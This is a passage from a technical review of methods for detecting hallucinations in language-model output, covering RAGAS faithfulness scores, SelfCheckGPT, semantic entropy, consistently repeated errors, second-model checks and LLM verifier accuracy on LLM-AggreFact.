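Li and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers by cause, but their other experiments suggest that the search caused a large share of them. They created documents about a fictitious engineering firm and asked GPT-3.5 questions about them. It answered 98.5% correctly when the prompt contained the right document, but a system with a deliberately simple keyword search answered only about 30% correctly.

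Later work also finds that faithfulness is a poor indicator of search quality. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) built many versions of a RAG system by changing its components. Across 113 versions, the correlation between RAGAS faithfulness and a standard measure of how well the search ranked relevant documents was −0.01. They measured the two on different sets of questions, which would weaken any correlation, but a close relationship should still have been visible.

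*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions using DeepEval, another evaluation library. The score for how much of the needed evidence the search found ranged from 0.775 to 0.887, while faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. A narrow range in faithfulness would be expected if the model was following its instructions, because a model can write a faithful answer from whatever passages it receives.

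Faithfulness can rise while correctness falls. Levy and colleagues enlarged a document collection from about 5,000 to 50,000 documents by adding irrelevant ones. For their standard system, faithfulness rose from 0.739 to 0.793, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. That fall is only about three questions out of 43, so it could be due to chance. But Levy and colleagues point out that faithfulness can increase without the answers improving if both the passages and the answers become vaguer.

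One of their other systems had a faithfulness score of 0.935 with 50,000 documents but an exact-match score of only 7%. Some of the remaining 93% of answers may have been correct, because exact matching rejects a correct full sentence if the reference is a single name or date. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can infer little about one score from the other.

### Agreement with people in 2026

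RAGAS may still be useful for the narrower task of checking whether the retrieved passages support an answer. Levy and colleagues tested version 0.4 with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two people experienced in evaluating RAG systems scored 50 answers from 0 to 1, using only those passages as evidence.

| | The two annotators | RAGAS and the first annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
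| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% |
| Average difference | 0.07 | 0.11 |

RAGAS's Pearson correlation with the second annotator was 0.77. These results are good, but clearly short of a second person's. Almost half of RAGAS's scores differed from the first annotator's by more than 0.1, so a developer shouldn't make much of the difference between scores of 0.75 and 0.85 on a single answer. RAGAS's average score was also higher than both annotators' averages, by 0.02 and 0.06.

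Rehman and colleagues found a weakness that may not show up in average scores. They built three small RAG systems, based on an anatomy textbook, a policy brief about social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and asked each one 30 questions that could be answered from its document. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, split them into 383 statements and judged each statement. Two people then judged the same statements.

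| Document | Statements | Agreement between people | Kappa between people | Agreement of judge with people | Kappa of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong and attribute the low kappas to the small number of unsupported statements. Kappa does become unstable when one label is rare, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two people judged the same data and still had kappas of 0.60 to 0.75.

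For the policy brief, the published figures imply that the annotators marked an average of about 11 of the 175 statements unsupported, while the judge marked only one, which neither annotator had marked. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators on 93% of statements but missed every statement they considered unsupported. A developer who uses faithfulness to find invented details needs the judge to catch those statements.

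GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably catch more unsupported statements. The study also had too few of these to measure the miss rate precisely. It probably overestimates the full procedure's accuracy, though, because the annotators judged the statements that GPT-4o-mini had extracted. If the extraction step left out an unsupported detail, neither the judge nor the annotators would have counted it.

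Agreement with human scores also seems to be moderate on real user queries. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They had the language model Qwen3-32B, rather than RAGAS, score faithfulness and answer relevance from 1 to 5. Three people also scored 100 of the answers, and the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.78 for answer relevance.

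The judge's scores differed from the human ones by only about 0.2 points on average. With a correlation of 0.59, this small error suggests that most faithfulness scores were close together, so there were few differences to rank. When the system found documents and answered, the average of faithfulness and answer relevance was between 4.29 and 4.41 for all five search methods that Hussain and Nielbo tested. The methods differed far more in how often they found any documents, from 63% to 86% of real users' queries. For this system, the developers learned more from counting unanswered queries than from the judge's scores.

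#### The effect of the prompt and the judge

Faithfulness also depends on how the subject model writes. Levy and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same passages for 50 questions and changed only the requested length. Faithfulness averaged 0.82 for one-sentence answers, 0.86 with no length instruction and 0.64 for detailed answers.

Levy and colleagues say short answers score higher because they contain fewer claims that the judge could reject. That can't be the full explanation, because faithfulness is the share of claims the judge accepts as supported. If each claim had the same chance of being supported, a longer answer would have more rejected claims but the same expected score. Either the extra claims in the detailed answers were less often supported, in which case those answers deserved their lower scores, or the judge made more mistakes on long lists of claims.

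A different prompt, which asked the model to cite a passage for each claim and to say if the context was insufficient, had the opposite effect. With a collection of 100,000 documents, it raised faithfulness by 16 to 18 points compared with asking for one sentence. Developers who compare two search methods should therefore keep the answer prompt the same, since changing it can easily affect the score more than changing the search method does.

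Faithfulness scores also depend on which model is the judge. On 80 answers, the Spearman correlation between scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 0.42, although their averages were close, at 0.879 and 0.860. If most answers scored near the top, small disagreements could produce a correlation this low. Even so, scores from different judges are not interchangeable for single answers.

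Small differences between systems are hard to confirm by any method. Levy and colleagues had two language models compare pairs of answers from 12 versions of their system, choosing mostly pairs with similar RAGAS scores. The models called 79% of the comparisons ties. The ranking from the remaining comparisons correlated at −0.36 with RAGAS's ranking, but with only 12 versions, that is compatible with no relationship.

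### Other scores called faithfulness

DeepEval has a score with the same name, but it can give very different results. When Bal and Puhan ran their biomedical system without retrieved passages, its faithfulness rose to 0.978, higher than with any search method. Answer relevance fell to 0.287, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 with passages.

Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval's score counts the claims that do not contradict the passages. Without passages there is nothing to contradict, so almost every claim passes. RAGAS's definition counts only claims that the passages support, so an answer that makes factual claims without any passages should score 0. Some of the answers without passages may also have been refusals, because Bal and Puhan's prompt told the model to say when the evidence was insufficient.

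The difference also matters when the search does return passages. Suppose a passage says only that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the answer adds that the drug was approved in 1998. The date fails a check for support but passes a check for contradictions. Invented details often concern things the passages don't mention, so a score based on contradictions will miss many of them. Bal and Puhan's scores of about 0.9 with retrieved passages therefore can't be compared with RAGAS scores of 0.9, and they are weak evidence for the study's conclusion that a careful prompt suppresses invented content.

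Dong and colleagues replace the verdicts with graphs. A language model turns the answer and the passages into two graphs made of triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Anna, manages, Ben". The program then links subjects and objects with similar meanings across the two graphs. One version of the score is the share of the answer's subjects and objects that a short enough path connects to a subject or object in the passages. Dong and colleagues report that their method is more sensitive than RAGAS when answers are completely right or completely wrong.

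The path-based score can miss subtler errors. If the passage says that Anna manages Ben and the answer says that Ben manages Anna, both names match perfectly and the answer gets the highest score. This may be why Dong and colleagues found little correlation between the path-based score and RAGAS's faithfulness score.

### Making reference answers from a database

Li and colleagues' way of generating questions is a practical alternative for companies that already keep some of their facts in a database. Their commercial database had only 11 rows and 12 attributes but yielded 198 questions, and a larger one for the fictitious firm, with 49 rows, yielded 942. GPT-4 can write the question templates from the table and column names alone, so the company need not send its private data to an outside model.

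The rewordings also help developers find the cause of an error. If a system gets every version of a question wrong, the documents probably don't contain the fact, or the search can't find it. If it gets some versions right, a developer can compare the documents the search returned for each version. If a wrong answer was based on the same documents as a correct one, the language model probably caused the error, since those documents contained enough evidence.

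This method works only for questions with a single short answer that a database query can return. It can't produce a reference for a request such as "What are some major rail projects we've been involved with?", because the database has no definition of "major". It also doesn't cover questions that need several steps of reasoning or a long explanation. For all of these, developers still need people to write or check reference answers, at least for a sample large enough to show how often an answer with a high faithfulness score is wrong.

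## Checking an answer against repeated samples: SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for developers who can only send questions to a model and read its replies. It relies on the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next word. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a high probability because many training texts describe him that way. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. If the model completes both sentences again, it will probably still call Messi a footballer, but it may give John Smith a different profession.

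SelfCheckGPT treats details that stay the same across repeated samples as true and details that change as invented. FacTool's self-check baseline is a different method that doesn't use repeated samples.

### From samples to a score

SelfCheckGPT first generates the main answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0 the model picks the most likely words. SelfCheckGPT then asks the same question 20 more times at temperature 1, which allows less likely words to appear. It compares each sentence of the main answer with the 20 samples and scores it, usually from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent). A passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

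Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare a sentence with the samples. The first, BERTScore, uses numerical representations of the words to find the most similar sentence in each sample. The second writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer from the original text. The third counts words across the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word.

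The fourth uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a small trained classifier judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For sentence $r_i$ and sample $S^n$, let $z_e$ and $z_c$ be the classifier's raw scores for "implies" and "contradicts". With $N$ samples, the sentence's score is

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{NLI}}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

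The fifth asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. If $x_i^n$ is 0 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0.5 for any other reply, then

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{Prompt}}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

In this example, Marta Lindqvist, the invented chemist from earlier, won the Berg Prize in 1961, but the main answer contains the sentence "She won the Berg Prize in 1958." The table shows the results of the prompt method with five samples, first for a model that is guessing the year and then for one that has learned the wrong year from its training data.

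| Sample | Year given by the guessing model | Score | Year given by the model that learned 1958 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1958 | 0 | 1958 | 0 |
| 2 | 1961 | 1 | 1958 | 0 |
| 3 | 1958 | 0 | 1958 | 0 |
| 4 | Prize not mentioned | 1 | 1958 | 0 |
| 5 | 1963 | 1 | 1958 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program would flag the guessing model's sentence. The other model's sentence would get a perfect score, although it is just as false. More samples wouldn't help, because they would all contain 1958 too.

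A smaller problem is that the prompt method counts the fourth sample as a disagreement, even though it neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. The NLI formula leaves out the classifier's "neither" option, so a sample that doesn't mention the prize could score anywhere between 0 and 1.

### The 2023 test

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve for three tasks and, in the last column, the Pearson correlation with human scores for whole passages, all multiplied by 100. The third and hardest task is to find entirely invented sentences, after excluding the 32 passages that contain nothing else.

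| Method | Sentences with errors | Accurate sentences | Entirely invented sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 | |
| GPT-3's own average word probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
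| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| Prompt, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 |

The prompt method did best of the five. Its 93.4 for finding errors is less impressive given that random scores would get 73.0. Its 67.1 for finding accurate sentences is a bigger improvement on chance, but a developer who used the method to select true sentences would still have accepted many false ones.

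The last row shows how much the method loses by not using evidence. Giving the same prompt only the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article raised the passage correlation from 78.3 to 85.9 and the score on the hardest task from 53.2 to 65.3. It also needed one comparison per sentence instead of 20. For a passage of eight sentences, the full procedure needs about 160 comparisons, plus the generation of 20 samples. Using four samples avoids most of this computation and still gave a correlation of 76.5.

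The result holds when a newer model makes the comparisons. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) reran the prompt method on the same data with Llama 3.1 70B and got 93.6 for finding errors. But GPT-3 wrote the passages in that data, so the test doesn't show whether the method finds errors in text written by newer models.

Sawczyn and colleagues also built a second dataset, with answers to varied knowledge questions, on which the prompt method scored 46.9, against 21.7 for chance. Much, but not all, of the drop from 93.6 on the GPT-3 biographies reflects the new dataset's lower share of sentences with errors. The method closed 76% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on the biographies, but 32% on the new dataset.

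### Semantic entropy

Short answers allow a simpler check, since the program only has to count how many different answers it gets. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer to question $x$ falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

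$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

If the model's word probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can serve as an estimate of $P(c\mid x)$. Ten samples that all give 1958 have an entropy of 0. If five give 1958 and five give 1961, the entropy is 0.69, and if all ten give different years, it is 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning.

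For biographies, the program splits the text into claims. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer and samples new answers to them. Comparing whole biographies would work badly because one sample may cover the person's family and another their profession. The model would look uncertain about the facts when only its choice of topics had changed.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method finds arbitrary errors, meaning those that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors that a model has learned from bad training data and repeats every time, which they say need separate treatment.

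### Errors that repeat

That exclusion matters more if more errors repeat. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated repeated errors from other errors in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as repeated only if all 15 samples had the same meaning. They tested how well four kinds of detector could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

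| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 at detecting errors that varied between samples, but 0.36–0.54 on errors that were repeated. A score below 0.5 means the repeated errors looked more trustworthy than the correct answers, some of which varied between samples.

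Much of that fall follows from the definitions. An error counts as repeated if the samples agree, and semantic entropy measures whether they agree, so it was unlikely to do well on repeated errors. But the other three detectors don't compare samples, and they also did worse on these errors, which suggests that repeated errors really are harder to recognise from the model's own behaviour.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) address this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They took three samples per question from four small open models and counted an error as repeated if at least two samples gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between samples detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 and repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55. They then compared the same two groups using measures that weren't part of the definition. When they used differences in wording across the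 full responses, the AUROC gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29. Some gap was still to be expected because this measure also compares samples. Their stricter test used signals from a single response, which they could record for two of the models. Repeated errors were harder to detect in all six cases, though the difference was statistically significant in only four.

These results explain why one average can hide the problem. If a share $s$ of the errors repeat, and the detector's AUROC is $A_r$ on those and $A_v$ on the rest, its overall AUROC is

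$$A=s\,A_r+(1-s)\,A_v$$

For one of the four models, LLaDA, 77% of the errors on trivia questions were repeated. The method scored 0.51 on those errors and 0.96 on the others, which gives 0.61 overall. It therefore works very well on about a quarter of the errors and not at all on the rest, but a developer who saw only the 0.61 might conclude that it works moderately well on all of them.

#### Which models and questions produce them

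The share of errors that a model repeats varies a lot between models. In Darshan and colleagues' tests, it was 59% to 77% for three models but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream. LLaDA and Dream got 347 of the same questions wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the opposite happened on only 17. So a developer can't tell from the question alone whether sampling will reveal an error.

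Larger models make fewer mistakes, but sampling seems to miss a greater share of them. Tan and colleagues counted varying and repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the number of varying errors fell sharply, but the number of repeated errors, which sampling misses, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The low temperature may have inflated the count of repeated errors, since some of these answers would vary at SelfCheckGPT's higher temperature.

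Training methods may add to the effect. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* found in January 2026 that a model's responses became more alike as reinforcement learning went on. If that also happens when the model is guessing, it will repeat more of its guesses, and the samples will be less useful for checking its answers.

Still, resampling can work well for newer models on text such as biographies. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested seven models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 families on FActScore data. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and at least 0.89 for the other six. The AUROC was 1.00 for GPT-4.1, probably because that model made few errors. Biographies suit the method because a model trained on little text about a person has to guess dates and employers, and its guesses vary between samples.

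Models can repeat the same error consistently when it reflects a popular misconception. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and changed only the form of the prompt, for instance by shuffling the options. Accuracy was similar, about 25% to 30%, on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Errors on TruthfulQA mostly stayed the same when the prompt changed, while those on Med-HALT were mostly random. Ganesh and colleagues also tested existing error detectors and concluded that they detect consistency rather than correctness.

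Medical errors can also repeat, which may make them more dangerous than random ones. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, one version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might notice a problem with the first version, but the second version's repeated answer would only seem more reliable.

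### Rewording the question

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, tried to catch errors that a model repeats across samples by rewording the question. GPT-3.5 kept answering no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and gave false divisors. It correctly answered yes when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself. Their method has a model write ten rewordings, discards any that change the meaning, and measures how many of the new answers conflict with the original one. It compares each answer together with its question, because a "no" to one wording can mean the same as a "yes" to another.

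| Question set | AUROC, same question repeated | AUROC, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators and their colleges | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The first two results are weak evidence about ordinary use because the correct answer never varied within a set. Every number in the first set was prime, so the answer was always "yes", and the answer to every senator question was "no". A rewording that only made the model more likely to say "yes" about primes would have produced an excellent score. The gain was about 7 points on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which contain open questions with many possible answers.

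Even that gain may not carry over to newer models and longer texts. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, rewording the question did 3 to 5 points worse than repeating it for all seven models. A third method, which checks whether an answer stays consistent across different contexts, beat repetition for most of the models. Rewording can only expose an error that depends on the wording. If a model has learned 1958 as the year of Marta Lindqvist's prize, it will probably give that year however the developer asks.

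### Asking a second model

Another model may not have learned the same mistake, but it is useful only if it can answer questions on the subject. Zhang and colleagues put the original and reworded questions to a second model and checked whether its answers agreed with the first model's. On HotpotQA, using the open model Guanaco this way raised the AUROC to 0.880. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was only 0.727, lower than with rewording alone. In a test containing only wrong answers about senators, checking against Guanaco exposed 46% of them and checking against Falcon, a smaller model, exposed 21%, because both models often declined to answer.

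The second model also has to make different mistakes, and the evidence on this seems contradictory at first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. This happened 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

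These percentages have different denominators. Suppose a first model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gets 20 of those wrong, with the same wrong answer as the first on 10 of them. The models agree on 50% of the questions that both get wrong, but the second model repeats only 10% of the first one's errors. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement, because they offer few wrong answers.

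The 10% is more useful to a developer because it is the share of errors the second model would miss. It will be low if the second model is much better than the first, as Llama 3.1 70B probably was, but a developer who already uses one of the best models has no much better model to check it with. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across companies. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 points more often than otherwise comparable pairs, so using another company's model helps less than one might hope.

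Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer. Giving the weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the result.

Tan and colleagues propose a different use of a second model. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier checks the second model's internal activations for signs of an error. Combining this with the same kind of classifier for the first model raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. This is the best result they report for such errors, but it requires access to the internals of both models and a set of answers already labelled right or wrong. Reference-free evaluation was supposed to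 make such labels unnecessary.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing answers with outside evidence as the most direct check for errors that come from wrong knowledge. In the prize example, one reliable page giving the year as 1961 would be a better check than any number of further samples.

### Comparing single facts

SelfCheckGPT gives one score to a whole sentence, even if only the date in it is wrong. FactSelfCheck instead breaks the answer into triples of subject, relation and object and checks each one against the samples. In the version that worked best on the GPT-3 biographies, a language model reads each sample and decides whether it supports the triple. The triple's score is the share of samples that don't support it.

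Sawczyn and colleagues' method scored slightly lower than SelfCheckGPT at detecting bad sentences in the GPT-3 biographies (92.5 against 93.6). For single facts it scored 93.4, compared with 86.2 for SelfCheckGPT and 65.8 for chance. The single-fact comparison favours the new method, because SelfCheckGPT had to give every fact the score of the sentence it came from. GPT-4o also labelled the facts, using each person's Wikipedia biography.

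Smaller units seem to help with corrections. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to fix the biographies without consulting any source. With no hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual, compared with 25% when GPT-4o was given a list of suspicious sentences and 31% when it was given a list of suspicious facts. Most sentences were still wrong, since flagging an error, such as an invented date, doesn't supply the correct information.

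Like SelfCheckGPT, FactSelfCheck misses errors that appear in every sample. If every sample gives the prize year as 1958, the triple containing that year gets a perfect score even if the year is wrong.

### Correct answers that vary

Sampling can also make a correct answer look wrong. A Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998". Some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. Farquhar and colleagues' program put these in separate groups because the year alone doesn't imply the day. As a result, it wrongly flagged the answer. A looser rule would have accepted the answer, but might miss an invented day in a question where the day matters.

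The samples can also be less accurate than the answer they are supposed to check. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about a US senator that ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0 but wrongly several times at a higher temperature. A strict rule can reject correct answers in such cases, as in the test on company questions, where the adapted SelfCheckGPT rejected half of the correct answers.

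SelfCheckGPT can also flag a correct detail as false if the model mentions it only occasionally. If the main answer correctly adds that Marta Lindqvist played the cello, and none of the samples mention it, the prompt method will probably give that sentence a score of 1. Asking a separate question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do for biographies, avoids this but requires more calls to the model.

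*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors lost much less performance than the models themselves in languages the models handled badly, even though correct answers could vary more in those languages. The study tested four Mistral and Llama models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy on questions about capitals averaged 77% in English and fell by about two thirds in Bengali and Urdu. Model accuracy fell by roughly six times as many points as SelfCheckGPT's AUROC in Bengali, and by seven times as many in Urdu.

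A small drop is less reassuring if the detector was weak to begin with. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both did worse than classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, in every language. Datta and colleagues used the word-counting version of SelfCheckGPT, which did much worse than the prompt version in the 2023 test, so a better comparison method might improve the results in these languages too.

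Even when AUROC is stable across languages, accepted answers can be less trustworthy in some of them, because trustworthiness also depends on the base rate of correct answers. On the questions about capitals, 77% of the English answers were correct, compared with about 28% of the Bengali ones. If a detector worked equally well in both languages, a larger share of the answers it accepted in Bengali would be wrong.

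## Errors in the language model's verdict

A verifier can give a wrong verdict even when the claim is clear and it has the right passage. To study this step alone, researchers give the verifier a claim and a document and compare its verdict with a human label. Because the verifier does not have to search for evidence, any mismatch comes from an error in the verdict or in the label.

The main benchmark for this step is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of summaries, answers based on retrieved passages and other text. Each item consists of one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). A verifier's overall score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets.

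### How a verifier reaches its verdict

Some verifiers, like the one in SelfCheckGPT's NLI version, are trained classifiers. They output a probability that the claim follows from the document, and a claim that scores above a threshold, usually 0.5, counts as "supported". MiniCheck, a family of small models trained largely on synthetic examples, works this way. Small classifiers are popular because they are cheap. Checking the whole LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 but as little as $1 with a small model.

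The alternative is to prompt a general language model. The only question in FActScore's prompt is "True or False?", while the FacTool and RAGAS prompts also require an explanation. An explanation makes a wrong verdict easier to diagnose but doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. Seo, Han and colleagues (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2025) trained a small model both to answer directly and to reason first, and it performed about the same either way.

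Worked examples in the prompt helped more. Nine examples raised the scores of all but one of the general models that Seo and colleagues tested, probably because examples show how to treat borderline cases that an instruction can't list. Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports a similar benefit from human-labelled examples.

The first language models prompted to judge factual correctness did it poorly. Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, compared scores from GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 with human ratings of summaries and found no correlation above 0.3.

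### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact's validation data. They split one of the 11 datasets into its four parts, making 14 sets in total. The two best verifiers had similar average balanced accuracy, with 77.4% for the largest MiniCheck model and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

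These two verifiers often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both verifiers marked unsupported by the number that at least one did. The result was below 50% on five of the 14 sets and below 65% on nine. If two verifiers each flag 100 claims and have 60 in common, this figure is 60 out of 140, or 43%. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with a different verifier.

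Evaluators with equal accuracy can also have opposite tendencies. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck had almost the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. On nine of the 14 sets, the share of unsupported claims caught was more than 10 points below the share of supported claims accepted. The same tendency appeared in the FActScore tests, where ChatGPT accepted too many claims.

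A verifier's tendency to accept or reject too many claims matters when a developer uses its verdicts to estimate how often a system makes unsupported claims. All five verifiers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72% on TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries. Yet GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.3 percentage points, and one MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. When a whole summary counted as wrong if any claim in it was unsupported, the underestimate grew to 18.3 points and the overestimate to 21.2.

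An evaluator can misjudge some systems more than others. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of the small models it evaluated by 7.3 points and that of the large models by 0.8, so a comparison based on its verdicts would exaggerate the large models' advantage.

Godbole and Jia also report that GPT-4 Turbo ordered 26% of system pairs incorrectly and MiniCheck 20%. These errors are less serious than they sound, because no verifier put the significantly worse system ahead. A pair counted as incorrect if the verifier found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. Most pairs were also too close for the human labels to separate, so the test provides little evidence of how well verifiers rank systems that really differ.

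#### Adjusting the threshold

A developer with some human labels can correct an estimated error rate by moving the threshold. Godbole and Jia tested this on the four parts of RAGTruth, a dataset of text written from supplied documents. They tuned MiniCheck's threshold on labelled claims from one system and applied it to five others. The table shows the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points.

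| Source of the text | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Yelp business data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. As in the FActScore tests, an estimated error rate is right when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Suppose 92 of 100 claims are supported, and a verifier rejects 10% of these. It wrongly rejects about nine claims and can wrongly accept at most eight, so it must overestimate the error rate. An accurate estimate requires a more lenient threshold, at which the verifier accepts more of the unsupported claims.

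### Paraphrase and scattered evidence

Verifiers tend to treat shared wording as evidence that a claim is supported. Godbole and Jia measured the share of two-word sequences in each claim that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers accepted about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document, such as a sentence repeated with one name changed. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words.

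This could penalize a subject model for writing well, since a good summary rarely copies whole sentences. It may also affect rankings of current models. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, note that on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2026, the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Vectara's original leaderboard gets its rates from a trained classifier. The newer models may add more unsupported details, but they may also paraphrase more, and the leaderboard's figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

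Evidence that is spread across a document causes a different error. Verifiers with a short input limit cut a long document $d$ into chunks $d^{(1)},\dots,d^{(K)}$ and accept claim $c$ if any one chunk supports it:

$$A(d,c)=\max_{k}\,A\big(d^{(k)},c\big)$$

Suppose a report says on page 2 that Mayor Holm opened a bridge and on page 40 that Holm later went to prison. The full report supports the claim that the mayor who opened the bridge went to prison, but a chunk containing only one of those pages does not.

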